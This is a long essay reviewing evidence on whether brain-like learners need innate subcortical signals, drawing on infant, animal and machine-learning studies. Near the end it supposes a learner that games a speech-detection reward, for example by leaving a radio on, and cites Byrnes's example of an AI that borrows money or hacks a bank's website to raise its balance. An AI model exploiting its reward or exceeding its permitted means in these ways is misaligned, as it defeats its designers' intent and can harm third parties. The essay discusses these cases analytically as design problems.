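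People who have never seen anything have a face area, but monkeys that could see everything except faces do not. One difference is that blind people have touched faces, heard voices coming from them and talked about them all their lives. If the face area has early connections to areas that handle voices or social interaction, those areas could train it without visual input. The researchers who turned drawings into sound consider this possible, but say genes might also set some of what the region computes. In either case, the face area's location depends on more than where faces fall in the visual field.

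### Sight that arrives late

Some children are born with cataracts so dense that they see little more than light and dark, and have surgery years later. In *Emergence of Categorical Face Perception after Extended Early-Onset Blindness*, Gandhi (2017) found that newly sighted people could not distinguish faces from other things at first, but improved markedly over the following months. If an innate face detector had survived the years of blindness, they might have been expected to recognise a face as a face straight away.

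This result is weaker evidence about newborns than it seems. Judging whether something is a face tests what people can consciously report, whereas the newborn's bias only turns the eyes. The detector could also have faded, or lost its connections, during years without clear images. The improvement is more informative because it shows that an older brain can still learn the category.

Telling individual faces apart is much harder to learn late. Researchers followed 36 people in India who had been blind or nearly blind since infancy and had surgery between the ages of 5 and 23. Before surgery, some saw worse than a newborn, while others saw at least as well as one. Three or more years after surgery, the first group could recognise particular flowers and bicycles about as well as children wearing goggles that blurred their sight to a similar degree, but had made no measurable progress with faces.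 The second group improved at both.

The researchers suggest that blurry early vision trains the visual system to take in a whole face at once instead of relying on small details. A newborn's vision is blurry because its eyes and brain are immature, so if they are right, this immaturity simplifies early learning without any signal about faces. But the samples were small, and a direct test found no reliable difference between the groups in their progress on faces and objects.

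People whose blindness lasted only a few months, until cataract surgery in their first year, tend to process faces abnormally as adolescents, although they tell objects apart normally. Discussing related work in LVPEI's *Sight and Sound*, the neuropsychologist Brigitte Röder describes "sleeper" effects, in which an early loss harms an ability that normally develops years later. Maurer concludes in *Critical Periods Reexamined* that vision loss does damage during several periods, and that their timing can't be predicted from the age at which an ability normally appears.

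Early blindness can impair the first stages of vision without impairing later stages as much. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, scanned people who had been blind for a short time early in life. Their early visual cortex still encoded simple features poorly, but later areas responded to categories much better than this would suggest. The researchers also showed sighted volunteers blurred, jittering pictures to imitate the patients' remaining visual problems. According to ScienceBlog, the volunteers' later areas responded less well to these pictures, so the patients' brains had probably adapted over years of seeing.

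Recovery can also be slow. *Increase in Neural Conduction Speed Following Treatment for Extended Visual Deprivation* measured how long signals from the eye took to produce a response in the brain. The delays fell to typical adult values about a year after treatment, but the improvement was almost ten times slower than in infancy. The late start slowed the development of this basic property without limiting its final level, but it seems to both slow face recognition and limit how good it becomes.

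Cataracts block visual experience, so an innate bias has no chance to select from it. To find out what the bias contributes, researchers need to study children who see well but attend to different things than most children do.

### Babies who attend less to people

Autism is the nearest natural example. Babies with an autistic older sibling are more likely than others to be autistic, so researchers can test them long before diagnosis is possible. Elisa Di Giorgio and colleagues tested such babies as newborns in 2016. Lemche (2020), in *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress*, reports that the at-risk newborns lacked the usual preference for faces and instead preferred upside-down faces and movement unlike that of living things. These preferences separated the at-risk babies from the others with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is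 perfect.

Only about one in five younger siblings of an autistic child is also diagnosed with autism. If the unusual preferences were typical of the at-risk group, most of the babies who had them probably did not become autistic. In that case, ordinary social development would not require the usual preference, though lacking it could still make autism more likely.

Warren Jones and Ami Klin (2013), in *Attention to eyes is present but in decline*, tracked where infants looked in videos of a woman talking to them as a carer would, at ten ages between 2 and 24 months. At two months, infants who were later diagnosed with autism looked at her eyes about as much as the others did. The time they spent looking at her eyes then fell between two and six months, and by two years it was roughly half the usual level. The main comparison included only 11 boys with a later diagnosis.

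These findings are hard to reconcile. If autistic babies lacked the bias from birth, they should have looked less at eyes at two months. The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things in different babies. Few of Di Giorgio's newborns would have become autistic, and a simple pattern of squares is not much like a woman's eyes. Jones and Klin think the early reflex may be intact in autism, and that the problem comes when a learned, voluntary interest in people should replace it. That change should happen at about the age when Morton and Johnson expected the cortex to take over control of looking.

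Sgadò and colleagues describe two explanations for the trouble that many autistic people have with faces. In one, weak social motivation gives the child less reason to look at people. In the other, a fault in the subcortical pathway reduces the child's exposure to faces, so the cortex has less to learn from. Harvard Medical School's *Face Value* draws a similar connection between autism and the macaques that had no face patches. The two explanations predict much the same behaviour. A third possibility is that the same genes affect the subcortical bias and the cortex separately.

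Experiments on animals can rule out the third possibility, though imperfectly. Valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, raises the risk of autism in children exposed to it in the womb. Chicks exposed to it in the egg lose much of their tendency to approach a stuffed hen, a face-like pattern, or objects that move as if alive. In the experiment with the hen, chicks without the preference still imprinted normally. This is close to the test missing from the imprinting research, which would remove the predisposition and leave the learning system working. However, the drug alters the activity of many genes, and a chick that imprints normally on one object may still have trouble with other social behavior.

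### Early damage beneath the cortex

Damage to some structures beneath the cortex does more harm to thinking if it happens early. *The Cerebellum, Sensitive Periods, and Autism* (Sam Wang, Alexander Kloth and Aleksandra Badura, 2014) reviews the evidence. An adult with a damaged cerebellum mainly has trouble with movement, and any problems with language or planning are usually milder. But damage around the time of birth can severely affect thinking and social behaviour, and one estimate in the review is that it makes autism about 36 times as likely. Wang and his colleagues argue that the young cerebellum helps distant parts of the cortex to organise themselves, and they make a similar argument about the thalamus.

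This is what one would expect if the cortex needs the signal only while it is learning. But many of the infants were born very early and had other medical problems, so these cases do not isolate the effect of the missing signal.

These cases are also only indirect evidence about innate signals. If Byrnes is right to count the cerebellum and much of the thalamus as learning machinery, the cortex lost input from another learning system rather than from a source of innate signals. The cases show that a young cortex depends on other brain regions, but someone building an AI could take that as a reason to copy more of the learning system rather than more of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

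In the opposite case, the lower structures remain but have almost no cortex to train. In hydranencephaly, a stroke or infection before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. Bjorn Merker (2007) describes children with the condition in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, drawing partly on a week spent with five of them and their families. They were awake and alert, smiled and laughed, preferred certain people, toys and tunes, and turned towards what interested them. Some could work a toy with a switch. None of them learned to talk, and all needed constant care.

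Structures beneath the cortex can therefore do more than trigger reflexes. They seem able to distinguish good events from bad ones and to direct the child towards people, two of the things an innate teacher would have to do. The children also recognised familiar people, so some part of what remained could learn. But most still had scraps of cortex, which varied from child to child, though Merker thinks these were unlikely to work. His account also relies on his own observations and those of parents who knew how to interpret very small movements.

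The children's lower brain structures had years of experience and plenty of attention from other people, but the children developed neither language nor elaborate plans. Innate signals therefore cannot replace a cortical learner, whether or not they help one learn.

### Byrnes's argument from unusual social drives

Byrnes doubts that general intelligence depends on social instincts, because some people have it without the usual instincts. His examples are psychopaths, autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and SM, the patient with no amygdala. He suspects that each drive varies in strength between people and is so weak in some that it is effectively absent. He also wonders whether ordinary social instincts help at all, since he guesses that people who have them are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

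The argument works well against the strong claim that intelligence requires guilt or sympathy. If either were essential, no highly intelligent person could lack it, so a single clear exception is enough to refute the claim, however rare such people are.

SM's case and schizophrenia are weaker evidence about signals that matter only at the start of life, when Byrnes expects innate drives to be most useful. SM's disease probably did not destroy her amygdala until late childhood, when she could already talk and had learned a great deal about people. Schizophrenia usually begins in the late teens or in adulthood. Neither case shows what a baby's cortex would learn if the signal had never been there.

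SM is also a doubtful example because, by Byrnes's own division of the brain, she lost part of the Learning Subsystem. He places the amygdala there, along with the cortex. The amygdala learns to connect situations with innate reactions, but the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that produce those reactions survived in SM.

Psychopaths lack some of the innate signals but keep others. Byrnes says that those he has known were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, so other people still held their attention. They could also be curious, enjoy praise or want status. Their intelligence is good evidence that a learner can become capable without compassion. Because they are still interested in people, it is no evidence that a learner could do without that interest. Byrnes doesn't use it that way, since he lists a drive to attend to people among the things that may be essential.

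Autistic people provide a harder test of that drive, because some of them paid less attention to faces and eyes from their first year. Many have ordinary or exceptional intelligence, so a typical level of social attention is not necessary. But more than a third of autistic children in American surveys also have an intellectual disability, and many talk late or not at all. Reduced attention to people might contribute to this, or the same genes might cause both. Byrnes's examples are people who did become intelligent, so they show that a weak signal can be enough, but not how often it is or how much a weaker one would impair learning.

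Other signals may also compensate for the missing one. A baby who avoids looking at eyes can still hear speech, enjoy being held and watch what people do with their hands. Social signals could overlap as noradrenaline and acetylcholine do in a kitten's cortex. If so, each signal would look dispensable in studies of people who lack only that one, even if a child who lacked all of them would never learn to talk.

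Caregivers supply structure as well. A parent whose baby looks away can move into view, speak more loudly or try again later. *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys* tested the effect of such efforts on newborn monkeys, which were randomly assigned to groups. Some received extra time face to face with a human carer who made eye contact and smacked their own lips, a friendly signal among macaques. Others received only extra handling. At two months, the first group showed more social interest.

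An infant with a weak drive may do well because the adults around it have strong ones. Their instincts shape the environment it learns from. The researchers who raised monkeys without letting them see faces wore masks, but they also played with the monkeys several times a day, and the monkeys grew up sociable.

Nobody has grown up with a healthy cortex but no hypothalamus or brainstem, because the body cannot survive without them. The available human cases are therefore people who lack only a few innate signals, and they nearly always grow up around people who have all of them.

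## Computer models trained with and without innate signals

A researcher can train the same computer model twice, once with an innate signal and once without, and give both copies exactly the same experience, which is rarely possible with animals. If the model fails without the signal, a better learning algorithm might still succeed, so the failure shows that this algorithm needs the signal but not that every cortical learner does.

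### Learning about hands from what they move

Marblestone and colleagues cite *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) for their example of a crude detector that trains a better one. Babies learn early to recognise hands and follow another person's gaze. Both tasks are hard for a computer, and hands are hard to recognise partly because they keep changing shape.

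The innate signal in the model is a detector for "mover events", in which something moving makes a still thing move or change. The program divides each video frame into squares 30 pixels wide and looks for a square that meets four conditions:

1. It has been still for at least two seconds.
2. Motion flows into it and out again within a second.
3. It is then still for another two seconds.
4. It looks different from before.

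A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence, but a ball rolling past usually doesn't, because the square looks the same afterwards. The detector needs no information about hands, or even about object boundaries.

The program cuts out a patch around each event, labels it a hand, and tracks it for up to two seconds to collect more views. About 65% of the patches contained hands, which was enough to train an ordinary image classifier. At first, 97% of the classifier's detections were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly those grasping something.

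Two classifiers then trained each other. One recognised hands by their appearance and the other by their position relative to the face, shoulders and arms. When an arm was in a familiar position, the second classifier could find the hand even if its shape was unfamiliar, which gave the first a new example. The first could also find a familiar hand shape on an arm in a new position, which gave the second a new example. After three rounds, the combined detector performed nearly as well as one trained on hands that people had marked. The whole experiment used only about 65 minutes of video.

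To find out how much the mover cue contributed, the researchers replaced it with other cues, used each one to select 2,500 patches, and counted how many contained a hand.

| Cue | Patches that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Regions likely to contain some object | 0.2% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Any movement | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

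Plain movement is the fairest comparison with mover events because it uses much the same information. When the detectors were set strictly enough to find only 2% of hands, 27% of detections were correct for the detector trained on plain movement, compared with 91% for the one trained on mover events. However, half of the plain-movement patches came from a video of people walking without handling anything, which made the task harder for that cue. First-person videos of someone's own hands were also poor training material for recognising other people's hands.

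The model then uses the same events to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the model finds the face at the start of each mover event and labels it with the direction from the face to the point of contact. To estimate where a new face is looking, it averages the directions of the ten most similar faces it has stored. On people it had not seen, its accuracy approached that of two human observers. The researchers compared this stage with chance and with a version trained on contacts that people had marked, but not with a version that used a different cue.

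Besides the mover detector, which is simple to specify, the model has a second innate component, a ready-made face detector. The gaze stage needs it, and the classifier that uses body position also starts from the face. Ullman and colleagues justify this by citing Johnson and Morton's work on newborns and Sugita's work on monkeys. But the detector locates the centre of a face, and a newborn's bias towards top-heavy patterns hasn't been shown to do that.

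The cameras also stood still, whereas a baby's eyes jump often, so very little of the image on its retina stays unchanged for two seconds. A brain that used this rule would first have to correct for its own eye movements. The researchers leave open whether babies are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them early.

### What a later system learned without the cue

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained the network BabyZWM on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network received one frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. It trained without labels or a mover detector.

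BabyZWM then scored close to 100% on most parts of a test in which a hand pushed, lifted or separated objects. When the model predicted how an object would move, several of its components consistently tracked the hand. It had apparently learned from general prediction that hands make things move, which is close to what the mover cue supplies in advance.

This partly replaces the cue. The test showed the network where the hand would end up, which encouraged it to use the hand's position. The network never had to find hands in a photograph or judge where somebody was looking. It was also trained on about 800 times as much video as the 2012 model. The extra data may matter less than that ratio suggests, because a version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did almost as well on most tasks.

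The researchers did build some things in. They trained the network by showing it all of the first frame and little of the second, and performance was much worse when they hid equal shares of both. They also wrote short procedures for getting answers out of the network. One outlines an object by shifting a small patch and marking everything that the network predicts will move with it. Aw and colleagues call this combination of architecture, learning algorithm and procedures a "small, fixed scaffold", and suggest that evolution might wire similar procedures into a brain. None of it specifies hands, faces or people, so it is much closer to Byrnes's innate learning algorithm than to a teaching signal.

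### Telling a network what is alive

Ullman's later work tests whether one early concept helps a network learn the next. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025, revised 2026) uses a task from the psychologist Woodward in which a baby sees a hand reach for one of two toys, and the toys then swap places. Babies expect the hand to go to the same toy in its new position, but they don't attribute goals to inanimate objects in this way.

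The researchers built a cartoon version from icons. An animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, always followed its chosen object, while an inanimate one, such as a suitcase, always went back to the same place. Two otherwise identical networks had to predict whether the actor would go left or right, but only one received a label marking the actor as animate or inanimate. After 320 training examples, the network with the label was right every time and the other about 80% of the time. With four times as many examples, the network without the label reached only 87%. With unfamiliar actors, the network with the label scored 100% and the other 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

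These gains are large partly because the label supplies the one fact the rule depends on. A further, fairer experiment gave both networks extra frames that showed whether the actor could move by itself. One network first learned to sort actors on this basis and then used the result to make its predictions, while the other learned the whole task at once. The first network was nearly perfect. The second scored about 60% with the smallest set of examples, 74% with twice as many and 85% with the largest set.

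The steady improvement suggests that learning in stages reduced the data needed to learn the task, rather than making the task possible. The researchers also told the staged network which actors were animate while it learned to sort them. But the underlying signal is simple to specify, and newborn babies and chicks already have biases towards things that move as if alive.

Some large models trained on pictures and text now do well on a video version of the task without separate training on animacy. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave the expected answer for 85% of animate actors and 88% of inanimate ones, compared with 75% and 81% for adults. Others did much worse, including Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the expected answer for 37% of animate actors.

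### Waves before birth

Retinal waves give a learner much less information about the world than a mover detector does. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) asked how much structure a network could acquire from such waves alone. They used transformers, which have few built-in assumptions about images, because a convolutional network responds to edges even before training. They generated 160,000 frames of waves with a public simulator, using settings based on recordings from chicks. The networks learned to represent frames from the same 300-millisecond window similarly and other frames differently.

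After training, the networks had three features that newborn visual systems also have. Their early layers distinguished lines by tilt, their later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and the area of the image that affected each unit grew from layer to layer. Untrained networks had none of these features, and neither did networks trained on the same frames in scrambled order. The features therefore depended on the pattern of the waves over time, not just on the amount of activity.

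Pandey and colleagues' result is evidence that an innate signal can do part of what innate wiring does. They go too far in concluding that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, since genes build the retina that produces the waves. The result is also limited as evidence about capability, because they measured the networks' internal structure and not how quickly the networks later learned to recognise anything. Ordinary video might have produced the same three features. A builder who wanted the waves could supply them easily, since the simulator needs only a handful of settings.

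### One object after hatching

The same laboratory compares networks with newborn chicks, whose visual world is simple enough to copy. A chick raised with a single object, seen from a narrow range of angles, can later recognise it from new angles. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this with machine-learning systems, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled images. This difference seems to suggest that chicks have a great deal of innate help.

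However, the networks in that comparison were trained on different views from those the chicks saw. When Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the views a chick would have had in its cage, the networks learned to solve the chicks' recognition task. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) repeated the comparison with transformers, which also learned to recognise the object. Neither study tested a network with an added innate signal. Both compared networks with chicks, which have all their predispositions and had retinal waves before they hatched. The networks had neither, so recognising one object from a new angle does not seem to require an innate signal about objects.

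Those networks were given their images, whereas a chick has to move around to get them. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) gave the task to virtual agents that lived in a white chamber with one object. Only some of them imprinted on it, and agents with identical architectures learned to recognise objects in very different ways. The researchers infer that something in the chick's learning mechanisms steers it towards useful behaviour. An obvious candidate is an urge to approach conspicuous things, which researchers could test by adding that urge to half of the agents.

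The chick comparisons suggest that innate signals may matter more for collecting experience than for learning from it. But the comparisons involve a very simple world, so they don't show whether a network that can recognise one object in an empty room could also learn to live in a flock.

### Eight labels instead of a thousand

A very crude teaching signal can still have a large effect on what a network learns. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet, about a million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. They kept the photographs, architecture and training settings the same, but replaced the 1,000 category labels with between 2 and 64 broader ones. With eight categories, each label provides at most three bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> of 8),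 compared with about ten for 1,000.

The researchers then compared which pairs of pictures the networks, people and monkeys treated as similar. Networks trained on eight categories matched brain scans of eight people and recordings from two macaques at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 categories. The eight-category networks were also closer to human judgements of similarity than every other model tested, including much larger ones. Even when trained on only 10,000 photographs, networks that learned broad categories came closer to these judgements than a 1,000-category network trained on the full collection.

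The choice of categories mattered a great deal. Networks trained on categories based on raw pixel values resembled the higher visual cortex less than an untrained network did. The successful categories came from networks that had already learned to process images, so the new networks inherited some of that knowledge. A handmade set that combined three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors) also worked well. These distinctions are easy to describe, but a circuit that detects them in an image would be much harder to specify than one that detects moving objects.

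Mehta and Bonner suggest that the thalamus might supply coarse signals of this kind during development, because its connections with the visual cortex are already orderly in newborns. These connections show that a route exists, but not that it carries information about categories. Mehta and Bonner also mention the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex and dopamine as possible sources in the developing or mature brain.

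The thalamic relay from the eye is also unlikely to be the source by itself, because its signals are still close to the raw image and the pixel-based labels failed. In Yu, Katz and colleagues' simulations, that relay was much worse than V1 at separating faces from other things. The pulvinar is more plausible because it also carries signals from the colliculus. Movement could help at least to distinguish animals from everything else.

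A close match to human judgements doesn't make a network capable either. A network that can sort pictures into only eight groups can't tell a fork from a spoon, and Mehta and Bonner accept that fine distinctions require further learning. If the brain does use such labels, they would work best as support for that later learning.

### Learning from a child's point of view

Head-camera recordings let researchers train a model on something like a child's experience without including innate signals. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old, about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to match each video frame with the words spoken at that moment.

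Given a word and four frames from the child's recordings, the network chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A control network trained on the same frames and words with the pairings shuffled scored 26.7%. The original network scored only 34.7% on photographs of unfamiliar examples against a plain background. Vong and Lake later trained separate networks on recordings from three children and found that word meanings could be learned from each child's data (*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, 2025).

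Other networks have learned from such footage without any words, including those in Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake's 2024 work on learning vision from a child's perspective. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) says that earlier networks of this kind learned high-level visual categories and that the method is highly effective at learning useful visual features.

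It also reports Bowers's objection that these networks learn so differently from children that they support no conclusions about cognition. One difference is that the networks usually train on the same recordings many times. A version of BabyZWM trained on a single pass through one child's video, roughly in order of the child's age, performed about as well as the other versions, which partly answers this point.

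The largest test so far is less encouraging about vision. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, 40 times as much as Vong and colleagues used. The best network matched words to photographs of 60 everyday objects with 81.6% accuracy, but its visual system had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. Networks whose visual systems had learned only from the children's video did far worse, no matter how much of it they trained on, even when the test pictures came from the children's own cameras.

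Learning to see well enough was therefore harder than connecting words to things. Frank and colleagues note that a child might learn good visual representations from data or partly inherit them through evolution. Their comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, because internet pictures are richer training data, not an innate signal.

People were talking about something visible in only about 10% of the frames. Training on those frames alone raised the best network's accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of other frames slightly improved it. A signal that marked these moments would let a learner do better while ignoring most of what it hears.

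In this experiment, a commercial AI model that already knew the words did the marking. A baby would need another method, such as following the speaker's gaze, and the 2012 model shows one way a baby could learn to do so. The result also fits Reynolds's proposal that infants give extra weight to speech addressed to them, although the researchers selected frames by what was visible, not by who was speaking to whom.

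The networks still learned many nouns without such a signal, so these words don't strictly require one. But they learned differently from children. The networks improved from the first few hours of data, whereas children know few of the words at age one and then learn very quickly during their second year. "Hand" was one of the words that Vong and colleagues' network learned worst. The child had mostly heard it while playing with sand, so the network connected it with sand.

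### The child had already chosen the footage

A network trained on footage from a child's head camera has no innate drives, but the child who wore the camera did. The child turned towards some things, picked up others and prompted adults to talk about them. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement contributed to their network's success. Good results from this footage therefore don't show that a learner could learn without signals that direct attention.

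In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) measured part of this contribution. They tracked the eyes of 38 toddlers as each played with a carer and the same 24 toys, then cropped each video frame to the small area around where the toddler was looking. A network learned, without labels, to form similar representations of crops that were close together in time. The researchers varied the crop's location and tested how well the toys could be identified from the network's features.

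| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The area where the toddler looked | 86.3% |
| The centre of the camera's view | 83.8% |
| The whole camera view | 78.4% |
| A random area each time | 73.6% |

Models trained on cut-outs centred on the toddlers' real gaze scored nearly 13 percentage points higher than those trained with random gaze, but only 2.5 points higher than those trained on the centre of the camera's view. The centre partly tracks what toddlers are interested in, because they point their heads towards it. The small size of the cut-outs also helped, probably because they often contained a whole toy and little background.

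This is close to removing an orienting signal while leaving the learner intact, and the loss was moderate. But all the toddlers were at least a year old, so their gaze reflected a year of learning and any innate bias. The toys were also already in front of them. The signal was not simple to specify either, because the researchers recorded it from real children instead of writing a rule to produce it. They say the next step is to model the mechanism that moves the eyes.

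### Curiosity and the noisy television

Programmers often build a curiosity reward of the kind Byrnes describes by having an artificial agent predict what it will see next and giving it a larger reward when its prediction is further off. The reward is very simple to specify, and programmers don't need to know what the agent should learn about.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues trained agents with curiosity as their only reward, and the agents learned to play many Atari video games. Two agents playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game, learned to keep long rallies going. These results support Byrnes's view that novelty can get a learner started, but video games are a favourable case, because an agent that plays badly keeps returning to opening scenes it has already seen.

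Rewarding an agent for prediction errors has a weakness, because random noise keeps producing them. A television that shows random static is never predictable, so the agent never stops getting a reward for watching it. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and found that the noise could be a real problem for curious agents. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction errors in 1991 and described this problem the same year.

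*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the television's effect on a curious agent and on one that learns to reach a single specified goal. Adding the television reduced the curious agent's success rate by only about 11% and the other agent's by 8%. The curious agent also spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found the goal.

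*Beyond Surprise* (2023) includes the more important control, an agent with no curiosity reward. In a maze where agents could watch static at any time, only one curiosity method outperformed this agent, by a moderate margin (0.9 compared with 0.85). A curiosity reward can thus be essential in one environment and useless or harmful in another.

One remedy is to reward reductions in prediction error instead of the error itself. If an agent's error in predicting a corridor falls from 1.0 to 0.2 over several visits while its error in predicting television static stays at 1.0, a reward for error becomes five times larger for the static than for the corridor. A reward for the reduction in error totals 0.8 for the corridor and zero for the static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a recent version of this idea. Another approach estimates how much of the error comes from noise that learning cannot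 remove. In the 2021 work on noisy televisions, this approach was inspired by acetylcholine, which researchers associate with uncertainty.

These remedies are still simple to specify, but they don't solve the problem that worried Byrnes. An agent rewarded for progress would stop watching the television, but it could keep making progress on clouds or Rule 110 and never take an interest in people.

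## How much a builder would have to know about innate circuits

If a cortical learner needs innate signals, such as one that draws it towards people, its builder could copy the brain's version or make a substitute that does the same job. The substitute might require far less knowledge of the brain.

Byrnes thinks the necessary part of the innate circuitry is probably small. Category A, his list of what a learner may need for general intelligence, has only three entries. One is curiosity, which researchers have already studied at length in machines and people. Another is a drive to attend to things such as speech. He says a programmer needs only a reasonably accurate classifier of human language sounds to build that drive, and that existing tools make this trivial.

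The classifier can be rough, as a made-up example shows. Suppose speech makes up 10% of what a system hears, and the classifier detects 90% of the speech but also reacts to 5% of other sounds. Out of every 1,000 seconds, it picks out 90 seconds of speech and 45 seconds of other sounds. Speech then makes up two-thirds of what the system attends to, compared with a tenth of what it hears. Ullman's movement cue was about as accurate at finding hands, and that was enough to train a good hand detector.

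The same errors do more harm if the classifier controls a reward. A learner rewarded whenever the classifier detects speech might discover odd noises that also set it off, or leave a radio on all day. Byrnes describes a similar problem with an AI whose innate drive is to increase a bank balance. The drive works until the AI is competent enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website. He expects a learner to need the speech drive only early on, so the builder could switch it off before the learner became good at exploiting it, but nobody knows when that would be.

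Byrnes says a competent researcher might find a sufficient set of drives after a couple of tries, but it could also turn out to be extremely hard, and the set may need drives he hasn't thought of. His forecast for superintelligent brain-like AI is correspondingly wide, at 5 to 25 years or perhaps more. The estimate covers only making the system capable. He regards giving it motives that keep it safe as a separate, unsolved problem.

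### Thousands of cell types beneath the cortex

The brain's own set of innate circuits doesn't look small. Researchers have mapped the mouse brain cell by cell, sorting neurons into types by which genes are active in them. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, note that these maps contain thousands of types, with the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (a deep forebrain structure). The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but mostly repeat the same types. In The Scientist's *A Cell by Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*, the neuroscientist Hongkui Zeng recalls that the researchers had expected the rest of the brain to resemble the cortex.

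Chen and Macosko adopt Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering parts. They argue that in both, the number of cell types rises roughly as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent below one in the learning parts and above one in the steering parts. If the exponents were 0.5 and 1.2, to take invented values, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many cell types in the learning parts and about 250 times as many in the steering parts.

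They interpret the variety beneath the cortex as an enormous reward function. A chess program needs only a simple one, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An animal has many more ways to fail, so it needs separate aversions to pain, thirst, itching, nausea and loneliness, among other things. Experimenters have produced several of these states in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. If a capable learner needed this whole reward function, Byrnes's short list would be badly incomplete.

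But the number of cell types doesn't show how many of them help an animal become capable. Chen and Macosko's main example of complexity is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while adjusting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko estimate that the steering parts store hundreds of such behaviours. An animal needs these circuits to stay alive and therefore to learn, but a computer doesn't need them because it has no body to keep alive.

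Marblestone offers a reason why innate circuits would need so many cell types, whatever their function. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that genes can connect one particular cell to another without learning only if the two carry different molecules that let them recognise each other. The number of types would then reflect how much wiring the genes specify. A reflex for flinching from spiders might need as many types as a signal that teaches the cortex about faces. A signal can also matter a great deal and need very few types, as with the small cluster of cells that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline.

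The maps are also of mice, which have thousands of cell types but never learn to talk, so this much variety is not enough for human competence. Much of it presumably supports behaviour specific to mice. Chen and Macosko attribute the growth of general intelligence mainly to the learning parts. The human cortex became twice as large as the chimpanzee's within about six million years, and they think evolution achieved this largely by making more copies of the same units. They also argue that AI lacks the many opposing drives that keep an animal's behaviour in balance, but this concern is more about its goals than its abilities.

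They thank Byrnes in their paper for inspiring the concept and for help during the writing, so the paper isn't an independent assessment of his theory. Their interpretation of the cell counts depends on that theory, though the counts themselves don't. To test the interpretation, researchers would have to find out which of these cells send signals to the parts of the brain that learn, and what a young animal fails to learn without them. Marblestone told Patel that nobody yet knows how all the cells connect or what they do.

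The genome limits how much innate information there is to find. It holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that is used to run cells of any kind. In the interview, Patel suggests that a reward function could be as short as a line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little space, and Marblestone agrees. However, a short program can still be hard to discover. The genome encodes how to grow a brain, and nobody can read from it what the finished circuits will reward.

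### What language models can do without a brainstem

A large language model is a network that learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Engineers built AI systems on such models without copying any circuit from the hypothalamus or brainstem. By December 2026, these systems could often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and had proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades.

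This refutes the claim that a machine needs a copy of the brain's innate circuits to become highly capable. It is much weaker evidence that a learner doesn't need the help those circuits give, because language models get similar help from people.

Selection begins when people write the text a language model is trained on, because somebody thought each sentence was worth writing, usually for other people to read. The model has no control over its training data, so it can't devote its training to watching clouds, and any text about clouds contains what people found worth mentioning about them. The data is also entirely language, whereas a child has to work out which of the words it hears refer to something in view. Engineers then remove much of the text they consider useless and add more of what they want the model to learn.

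People also supply the rewards. After the first stage of training, companies commonly ask people to compare a model's answers and reward it for the kind those people prefer. They also reward it for solving mathematical problems correctly and for writing programs that pass a test. An untrained network would almost never earn these rewards by chance, but a model that has already learned from human writing sometimes gets the answer right at its first attempt, so there is correct behavior to reinforce. Learning from text thus serves part of the purpose Byrnes assigns to curiosity.

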